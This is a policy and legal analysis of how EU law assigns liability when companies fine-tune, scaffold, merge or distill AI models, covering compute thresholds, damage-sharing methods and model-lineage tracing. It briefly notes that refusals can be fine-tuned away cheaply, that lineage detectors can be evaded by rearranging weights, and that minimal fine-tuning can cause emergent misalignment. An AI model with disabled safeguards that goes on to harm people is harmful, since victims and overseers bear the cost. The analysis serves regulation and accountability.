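The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the party that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, someone else can become the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, explains that this can happen when a company puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

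A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Article 25 applies this rule to high-risk systems but has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg would extend the rule to these models by analogy. Otherwise, they argue, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

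Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

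The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing power when the model is larger. Under California's fixed limit, whether fine-tuning on a given dataset crossed the threshold would have depended on the size of the model.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect those risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

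Responsibility is less clear for modifications below the threshold. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible for updating the model's documentation, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require customers to report their changes and reimburse any fines. This is feasible for hosted models but much less so for open-weight models, where strict terms could also disqualify a less powerful model from the Act's open-source exemptions. An open-weight developer may therefore be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about.

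### How far typical fine-tuning falls below the line

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, one third is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, so exceeding the threshold takes about a third as much data as the original training. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a modifier would need more than 3.3 trillion.

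Few modifiers use close to this much compute. On the earlier estimate, typical fine-tuning of such a model would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is at least 33 times higher. The table assumes the same model, trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| Change to the model | Extra training operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt or scaffold | 0 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 10²⁰ | 0.0003% |
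| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Fine-tuning with 10% of the original compute | 10²⁵ | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with 40% of the original compute | 4 × 10²⁵ | 120% |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, because the Commission expects modifiers to use more compute over time. That could happen, because training after the initial run can take a lot of compute. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that it may have used 40% of the total for OpenAI's o1 model. If an outside company had done that later training, it would have added two thirds as much compute as the model already had, which is well over the threshold.

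A modifier that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute must use a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. In the example, the substitute is one tenth of the actual threshold. A company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would count as a provider if it could not estimate the original compute, but not if it could.

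Several modifications can also exceed the threshold together when none does alone. If three companies in turn each add 20% of the example model's original compute, they add 60% in total, but none passes one third. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not even specify whether one company's successive changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

An earlier draft would have closed part of this gap by also covering a modification that first pushed the combined total past 10²⁵ operations. For example, a company that added 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have become a provider under the draft. The final rule would not normally cover that company, because it added only 22% of the original computation.

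### What a compute test misses

Compute measures how much training someone did, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. Removing the example model's refusals might take very little training, because doing so would only uncover what the model had already learned. If 10 million tokens are enough, the modifier uses about 1/330,000 of the compute that would make it a provider.

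Small changes can also do damage by accident. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour substantially and unexpectedly. They conclude that regulators cannot assume a modification made with a small data set is harmless.

Scaffolding does not count towards the threshold because it involves no training. If an agent builder gave a model hacking tools and let it try a thousand times to enter a network, the compute spent on those attempts would not count. Under the AI Act, the builder is normally the provider of a system, not of a model. Hacker and Holweg explain that unless the system is high-risk or prohibited, the builder has only basic duties, such as transparency and making sure that staff understand AI.

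Distillation and merging cause different problems. When calculating a model's training compute, the Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, so a small student model could learn dangerous skills from a far larger teacher while its own total stayed low. For a merged model, the Commission includes the compute used to train all the combined weights. The guidelines do not make clear whether the same method applies to the one-third test. If it does, a hobbyist who merges two large models in a few minutes could become a provider because of training that other people did.

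The test can also cover modifications that add little danger. A company that used half the original compute to teach a model several minority languages would exceed the threshold, even if the model became no more useful to criminals.

Compute is still a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it without testing whether the model helps people build weapons. The guidelines call the one-third criterion "indicative", so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller but more dangerous modification as significant. But the FAQ presents the threshold more firmly, and most companies below it will probably assume they are not providers.

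### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a risk assessment, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if its change created or increased a major risk. To assess the risk, the modifier would work through what could go wrong and whom it could hurt, using a method engineers developed to rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they might occur and how easily someone would notice them.

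The result depends on the kind of modification. A tool that lets a model search an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might not. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually be acceptable, while a small amount of training on hate speech could make the modifier a provider. Someone who changes a model's weights to disable its refusals would normally become a provider, even if the change took little computing.

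Hacker and Holweg would not always give a modifier the duties of a model provider when a modification creates a serious danger. If a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt, for example, they would leave the case to ordinary tort law because the fault lies in the choice of documents, not in the model. For tools that retrieve documents, they would impose a model provider's duties only where the consequences could be catastrophic. Their examples concern documents and prompts more than autonomous agents, so it is unclear how they would treat an agent whose danger comes from a combination of ordinary tools.

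Hacker and Holweg's proposal also has a weak exception, which treats a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, provided that the reductions matter most for the model's intended purpose. This is sensible for a customer-service model that becomes more accurate but slightly ruder, but not for a medical model that becomes more accurate, less biased and much better at designing pathogens. A legislature that adopted the test should exclude catastrophic risks from this exception.

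#### The cost to small firms

Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that their full programme of testing and documentation could be too expensive for small firms, but they don't estimate the cost. They suggest a lighter version in which a small firm would carry out the scan, follow an established code of conduct and document its work with templates.

Suppose a small firm spends $2,000 on fine-tuning, and two employees then spend three days each on the scan. At $500 a day per employee, the scan costs $3,000, more than the fine-tuning. A firm that repeatedly built the same kind of product could reuse much of the work.

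The firm faces a larger burden if the scan finds a major risk, because it then becomes a provider. If the risk is systemic, the firm would have to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously), protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A firm with ten employees would probably abandon the product instead. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous product, but the prospect of losing the product also gives the firm a reason to scan carelessly and find nothing. Hacker and Holweg propose lighter duties for modifiers than for full providers, which would reduce this temptation. Regulators would still need to check some scans themselves.

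### Compensation for victims

Providers under the AI Act owe duties to regulators. A fine for breaking those duties does not compensate anyone, and the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act. For compensation, victims in the EU have to rely on national tort law and the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

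The Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market after the 2026 deadline. The 1985 directive still covers older products, including AI models already on sale. But the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so it could apply to a 2025 model that a company retrains and sells in 2027.

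The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software and AI systems. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

If product-safety law defines a substantial modification, the Directive uses that definition. Otherwise, to count as substantial, a change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. This fallback test does not depend on how much compute the change used, so a change that needed very little could qualify.

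As under the AI LEAD Act, someone who trained a model to stop refusing requests could argue that the change was not substantial because the developer had foreseen it.

Hacker and Holweg think the fallback test should not apply to AI, because the AI Act is itself a product-safety law. On their view, anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act would also become a new manufacturer under the Directive, if the Directive's other conditions are met. This rule would be simple, but combined with the Commission's one-third guideline, which does not bind courts, it would let most people who remove safeguards avoid a manufacturer's liability. Hacker and Holweg's own test avoids this because it would make many of those people providers.

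#### Open weights under the Directive

A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so a court could decide that even a stranger's retraining was within the developer's control. The modifier would not then become the manufacturer under this rule, and the developer could not escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. A court might reject this reading as too harsh. According to the Directive's introduction, a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another component merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but an open licence goes further by granting permission in writing.

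The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This would usually protect a hobbyist who publishes a modified model for free, but probably not a company that gives away weights to attract customers, since the Directive can cover products supplied free of charge in the course of business. If a company builds a hobbyist's model into a commercial product, victims can sue the company for defects in the model but cannot use the Directive against the hobbyist.

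#### What victims could recover

The original developer may remain liable even when responsibility shifts to a modifier. If the base model was already defective and contributed to the harm, victims can hold the developer and the modifier jointly and severally liable. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to victims. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, unless the developer still controlled the software or modification that caused it. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product its change did not affect.

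Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used only for business and any data used professionally. If a modified agent disabled a hospital's computers, patients injured as a result might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the Directive to recover its own losses.

Other victims have to use national tort law, where they normally have to prove that somebody was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier, but later withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg criticise the withdrawal because proving fault can be impossible when several companies have worked on a model. By contrast, under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim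 shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can still try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose the $2 billion of damage in the earlier example was all to private homes and the new Directive applied. If the developer's base model was defective at release and helped cause the damage, the victims could collect the full amount from the developer. If the defect came only from the modifiers' work, outside the developer's control, the victims could collect at most $55 million from the fine-tuner and the agent builder together. So more than $1.9 billion would depend on whether the court traced the defect to the base model or to the modifications.

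## Whether the hazard can be attributed to the developer or the modifier

A court that divides liability by what each party did has to decide how much of the danger each party added. Researchers can measure how much a modification improves a model, at least on ordinary tasks. Turning those measurements into shares of a loss is much harder, because the effect of one change often depends on other changes.

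### What modifications add, and what they cost

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training. Researchers had tested the techniques on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so the scores were hard to compare. The paper therefore converts them into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If an enhanced model performs as well as an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

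Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

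| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on selected benchmarks | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold for writing code | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
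| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the overall pattern is informative. The gains are also narrow, in that a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas twenty times more training would make it better at almost everything.

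Some techniques seem to improve a model far more when combined. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific data produced a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. When researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the gain exceeded 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Without a figure for repeated answering alone, we can't tell how much of the larger gain came from combining the two techniques.

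#### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent studies run one model in several scaffolds and compare the scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 100 software bugs to fix in three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one selected relevant material for the model to read and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over two runs.

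| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5. The best model was different in each scaffold. The researchers chose these three models because they had similar scores on a public leaderboard, which weakens the evidence that the scaffold matters more than the model. With only 100 bugs, a gap of two or three points between models could also be chance.

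The choice of model matters more when the models differ more in capability. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score on a similar set of bugs from 49.0% to 73.2%. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. In the same survey, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when testers moved it from a specialised coding scaffold to a general one.

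Other studies provide weaker or contrary evidence. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, but this was a difference of only 4 tasks out of 15, and random variation between runs was about half as large.

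A scaffold's effect may also be partly the original developer's work. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 20.5% higher in a scaffold made by Anthropic, its developer, than in a general-purpose one. This is probably because Anthropic trained the model to work well with its own tools. If an agent builder uses that scaffold and the agent does harm, a test that credits the whole improvement to the builder will overstate what the builder added.

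*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which may be the most useful of these studies for a court, analysed about 30,000 test runs from 22 benchmarks. It scored the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that the test conditions had no effect on the ranking. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds.

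An expert witness could therefore say with some confidence how capable the finished agent was, but would struggle to say how much of that capability came from the model. Testing the model in many scaffolds would help, but it would cost more. All of these experiments also test agents on legitimate tasks, and a modification that helps an agent fix software may have a different effect on its ability to attack a hospital.

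### Three ways to divide $2 billion

Even perfect measurements would not determine each party's share of liability. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a released model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. Fine-tuning or scaffolding alone raises this to 5%, and both together raise it to 30%. The two changes reinforce each other far more here than in the bug-fixing experiment. A user then succeeds at the task with the fully modified model and causes the $2 billion of harm in the earlier example. The user's own share is left out for now.

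At least three answers are defensible for the developer's share.

- **All of it, or $2 billion.** Without the model, neither modifier would have had anything to modify, and the success rate would have been zero.
- **6.7%, or $133 million.** The released model could succeed in 2% of attempts and the final agent in 30%, so the developer supplied 2/30 of the danger.
- **41%, or $822 million.** This is the developer's share by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing something that several parties produced together.

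To calculate the Shapley value, the parties' contributions are added one at a time, and each party gets credit for the rise in the success rate when it joins. Because that credit depends on who joined earlier, it is averaged over every possible order. The table shows the credit in percentage points.

| Order of joining | Developer | Fine-tuner | Agent builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, fine-tuner, agent builder | 2 | 3 | 25 |
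| Developer, agent builder, fine-tuner | 2 | 25 | 3 |
| Fine-tuner, developer, agent builder | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Agent builder, developer, fine-tuner | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner, agent builder, developer | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent builder, fine-tuner, developer | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.33 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| Share of $2 billion | $822 million | $589 million | $589 million |

The hazard is hard to attribute because the fine-tuner's credit differs from row to row. It is correct to say that fine-tuning adds 3 points if nobody has built a scaffold yet, and also correct to say that it adds 25 points if somebody has.

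Of the 30 points, the model alone accounts for 2 and each modification adds 3 on its own, which makes 8. The other 22 appear only when both modifications are present. The developer is responsible for all 22 under the $2 billion answer, the modifiers are responsible for them under the $133 million answer, and all three parties share them equally under the Shapley value. If the two modifications did not reinforce each other, the final success rate would be 8%, and the developer's share under the same three methods would be 100%, 25% and 62.5%, respectively. The range would still be wide because the modifications are useless without a model, but the lowest answer would rise from $133 million to $500 million.

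#### Why causation alone does not give shares

The ordinary test for causation gives shares of the harm that add up to more than 100%. Without the fine-tuning, the success rate would have fallen from 30% to 5%, so the fine-tuning was probably necessary in 25 out of every 30 successful attacks, or 83%. The same is true of the scaffolding, and the model was necessary in all of them. The three shares total 267%.

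The usual standard of proof is another problem, because a victim in a civil case generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an agent builder raised the success rate of attacks from 20% to 30%, its work was necessary in only a third of the successful ones. The victim might then fail to prove causation, and the builder would pay nothing even though it had made attacks 50% more likely to succeed.

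*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that this kind of test can leave several injurers with too little reason to be careful. It also finds that the Shapley value gives them the right incentives if they act at the same time. But developers and modifiers act one after another, so that result doesn't directly apply to them.

The Shapley value also has some attractive properties, which *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* sets out for companies that fix prices together. A party that adds nothing pays nothing, two parties with identical effects pay the same, and the shares add up to the whole loss. Some rival measures lack these properties. *Responsibility and blame* describes as counterintuitive that, under its measure, two people who dumped different amounts can be equally responsible even when one dumped 900 pounds.

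But the shares depend on how the court counts the parties. If one company had done both the fine-tuning and the scaffolding, the developer's share would rise from 41% to 53%, or $1,067 million, for the same model. Modifiers could therefore reduce their total share by merging. If the court counted the user as a fourth party without whom the harm would not have occurred, the developer's share would fall to 28%, or $567 million.

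The basic method also ignores blame. A fine-tuner that deliberately trained a model to attack hospitals gets the same share as one that was trying to help hospitals find weaknesses. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that a weighted version solves this and corresponds to the two steps in the American Law Institute's restatement, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights change how the parties split the points they produced jointly. If the court gave the fine-tuner three times the weight of each of the other parties, the fine-tuner would owe about $1,030 million, the developer $577 million and the agent builder $393 million.

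Experiments can't determine the weights, so somebody still has to choose them. In court, the method would probably be useful mainly for making a jury's reasoning explicit. A jury that assigns the developer 5% of the liability should be able to say whether it thinks the model contributed little or the modifiers behaved much worse than the developer.

### Whether the ability was latent at release

The $133 million answer depends on the claim that the released model could succeed in only 2% of attempts. The success rate might be that low because the model didn't know how to do the task, or because it usually refused. An ability is latent if the released model already had it but refusals, poor prompts or missing tools kept the model from using it. An ability is added if the modifier supplied something the model lacked, such as a private laboratory's data.

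An expert could test for this by retraining a copy of the released model to stop refusing, using data that contains nothing about the harmful task, and measuring its success rate on that task. Suppose the rate rose from 2% to 20%. By the same reasoning, the developer would have supplied 20/30 of the danger, and its share would be $1,333 million, ten times the original figure.

Evidence reviewed by Davidson and colleagues suggests that latent ability is common. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 at that task. The fine-tuning took about 0.31% of the original compute and brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks, so it plausibly taught the model little and mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Davidson and colleagues also found that many techniques work only on models above a certain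 size, so the gains depend on both the technique and the model. Many disputed abilities will therefore be partly latent and partly added.

The result of a test also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores of 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark, depending on that effort. In court, the developer's expert would have reason to make little effort, and the modifier's expert a great deal.

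The abilities an expert can find in a model also depend on when the expert tests it. A developer might test its model honestly with the best techniques available at release, and someone might invent a much better scaffold two years later. An expert using that scaffold would find an ability that nobody could have found at release. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers allow for this with a "safety buffer", which means adding protections before a model reaches the level of ability that seems dangerous. A court could similarly hold the developer responsible for abilities that people could bring out with techniques known at release, plus a reasonable margin for improvement. The court would have to decide how large that margin should be.

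Open weights make this evidence easier to obtain. Anyone who kept a copy of the original file can run new tests on it years later. For a hosted model, the developer may hold the only copy of the old version, and a court would need to order the developer to preserve it.

### Tracing which model it was

No one can test the base model without knowing which model it was. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but the site neither requires nor checks this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models listed no parent model.

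The tool modelDNA relies on a fine-tuned model's weights staying close to its parent's. It reads a small sample of a model's weights, always from the same positions, and compares them with samples from known base models. In a test on real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, though 107 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can also defeat most of the tool's checks.

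#### When nobody has the weights

After an attack, investigators may be able to send the model questions but not inspect it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a method for this situation. The method looks for multiple-choice questions on which the suspected base model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer. Models descended from that base model tend to make the same mistakes, while unrelated models seldom do.

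Stemma used 40 such questions for each base model and detected 87.8% of related pairs when set to allow false matches for 1% of unrelated pairs. It also worked when models ran with different prompts or document-search tools, which suggests that simple scaffolding does not hide the base model.

A 1% error rate is less reassuring when there are many possible base models. If investigators tested 100, including the right one, they should expect about one false match in addition to the true one, so any given match would be correct slightly less than half the time. The researchers did not test the method on people trying to evade it, and they warn against using it as the only basis for attribution.

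Stemma can show that two models are related, but not which came first or who changed what. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the order. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit this. If one of two related models shows the effect only for medical data and the other shows it for both medical and legal data, the second is therefore more likely to be the descendant.

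Their method named the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among seven models. If errors are independent, it would trace a chain of two modifications correctly only about 55% of the time. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had the training examples and every model in the family, and knew every task used for fine-tuning. Investigators would probably have much less information if the modifier had worked in private.

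#### Merged and distilled models

Investigators may still be able to trace a merged model to its parents. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so investigators can calculate which proportions best reproduce the result. For one merge of three models, modelDNA recovered the published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30% to within about one percentage point. But investigators must already have a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool wrongly assigned 44% of the model to a grandparent.

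These proportions also don't measure how much each model contributed to the danger. A model that contributed 30% of the weights could have contributed all of the knowledge about hacking, so a court should not treat the proportions as shares of liability.

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student model contains none of its teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the student's behaviour with that of an earlier version of itself, to see which teacher's answers have become more probable. In controlled tests with four possible teachers, this identified the right one almost every time. The method needs a suitable earlier version and assumes that the student had only one teacher. Rawat and colleagues add that today's models are already so entangled that it is often unclear which model was really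 the teacher.

A teacher's developer can prepare for this by watermarking the teacher's answers with a hidden statistical pattern that a student may pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96% to 100% of the students of each teacher tested, but at a threshold that would also flag up to one in 20 models that were not students. That error rate is too high for a lawsuit. Rawat and colleagues cite work showing that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks.

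None of these methods identifies the person who modified a model. For that, investigators need account records, payment records or a seized computer. If the attacker ran the model privately and then deleted it, investigators may have no model to test.

### Whether channeling avoids the problem

If all liability is channeled to the original developer, victims don't have to argue over each company's share of responsibility. Trout's exclusive version would end that argument altogether, but if the developer can recover money from the modifiers, the companies will argue over their shares in a second lawsuit.

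This is still better for victims, who don't have to wait for the companies to finish arguing. With several liability, the amount victims receive depends on the outcome of that argument. In the example, the modifiers have only $55 million between them, so victims would collect $188 million if the developer owed 6.7%, $877 million if it owed 41%, and the full $2 billion if it owed everything. With channeling, victims would collect $2 billion in all three cases, and at most $55 million would be at stake in the second lawsuit.

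The second lawsuit would matter much more if a modifier were rich. If a large bank had made both modifications, the developer could recover $0, $933 million or $1,867 million from it, depending on the method. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act directs courts to divide contribution among frontier developers by "proportionate causal contribution", which could support any of these three amounts.

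Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm. If that model was distilled from another, a law that channels liability to "the developer" would have to specify whether the term includes the developer of the teacher model, the one it was distilled from.

Tracing mistakes would also be more expensive. In a negligence case, a developer wrongly matched to an attack could still win by showing that it had been careful. Under strict liability it could not, and a false match could cost it $2 billion. A court that channels liability should therefore demand stronger proof of the model's identity than any single tracing method now provides, such as a match from two independent methods plus download or account records.

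## Who could pay for a catastrophe, and what insurance would change

Even if a court works out exactly what each party contributed to a harm, victims can collect only from parties that have money. A party that can't pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof. Such a party is also less careful, because it has no financial reason to prevent losses it could never pay for.

### Why a small fine-tuner skips a worthwhile precaution

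Shavell set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In it, someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000, because either would cost them everything they have.

In the earlier example, the fine-tuner is worth $5 million and its model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Suppose the fine-tuner is strictly liable, and that $1 million of testing and repairs would cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall by $18 million, from $20 million to $2 million. But the fine-tuner can lose only $5 million, so its own expected loss would fall from $50,000 (1% of $5 million) to $5,000. It would save only $45,000, so it would not spend the $1 million.

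This precaution would pay for itself only if a company had at least about $111 million to lose, so the agent builder, with $50 million, would skip it too. Under negligence, the fine-tuner would save the full $50,000 by clearing itself of liability, but that is still far too little to justify the precaution.

Shavell also shows that judgment-proof parties engage in risky activities too often. Even with the precaution, releasing this model costs society $3 million ($1 million for the work and $2 million in expected harm), so the release is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed that. The fine-tuner would release the model without the precaution for a profit of $60,000, because it expects to lose only $50,000.

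The original developer has the same problem when the harm exceeds its own worth. Suppose its model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $50 million. A developer worth $100 billion would save only $5 million in expected liability, so it would not take the precaution either.

One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a richer party connected to the injurer. The more control the richer party has over what the injurer does, the more this reduces risk. A developer that hosts its model can refuse a fine-tuning job, so making it liable for its customers' modifications could make those customers safer. An open-weight developer has no such control after release. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money to lose. They may be the only one of these remedies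 with much effect on a hobbyist with $2,000.

#### How many developers are judgment-proof

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a later paper than the one that proposed capped liability, examines which AI companies could pay $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, unless the disaster frightened them away. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which may give it more ways to raise money.

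Trout concludes, with some surprise, that being judgment-proof is not the main reason large developers spend too little on safety. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for market share and the founders' overconfidence probably matter more. This argument is persuasive for a $20 billion loss, but it applies less to a $1 trillion loss, which no developer's assets could cover. It also doesn't show that being judgment-proof matters little for modifiers, most of whom have far less money than the smallest of these companies.

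### What compulsory insurance would do

A party with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would go toward losses the injurer would not have had to pay anyway. A legislature that wants such parties insured therefore has to require them to buy insurance.

Suppose a law required the fine-tuner to carry $150 million of liability insurance, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $1.5 million without the precaution and $150,000 with it. The effect on the fine-tuner depends on whether the insurer can check that the fine-tuner took the precaution.

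| Fine-tuner's insurance | What the $1 million precaution saves the fine-tuner | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | No |
| $150 million, and the insurer can check | About $1.38 million | Yes |
| $150 million, and the insurer cannot check | About $31,500 | No |

In the bottom row, the insurer charges $1.5 million whatever the fine-tuner does. After paying that, the fine-tuner has only $3.5 million left to lose, so it has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Shavell (2005) describes this effect in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make the insured more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't.

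Shavell points out that compulsory insurance can also exclude people who cannot afford the premium, even when their activity would do more good than harm. A company can often borrow against its expected profits, but an academic who gives a modified model away has none. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead would avoid weakening the incentive to take care, but it would exclude more people, including almost every modifier if the possible loss were $2 billion.

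#### The objection that insurance makes companies careless

Insurance can make the insured less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If extra inspections and better staff training would not lower its premium, the utility may stop paying for them.

The usual reply is that insurers have their own money at stake and can act to protect it. For example, Trout says they can make customers pay part of each loss, set each customer's premium separately, carry out inspections, and refuse to cover companies that ignore safety standards. The obvious precedent is nuclear power, where engineers inspect American reactors for insurers. American car insurers also jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

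Insurers don't always do this well. Trout also cites cases in which they undercharged to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. But Trout reports strong evidence that companies with little to lose cause more environmental damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies as showing that compulsory insurance can help.

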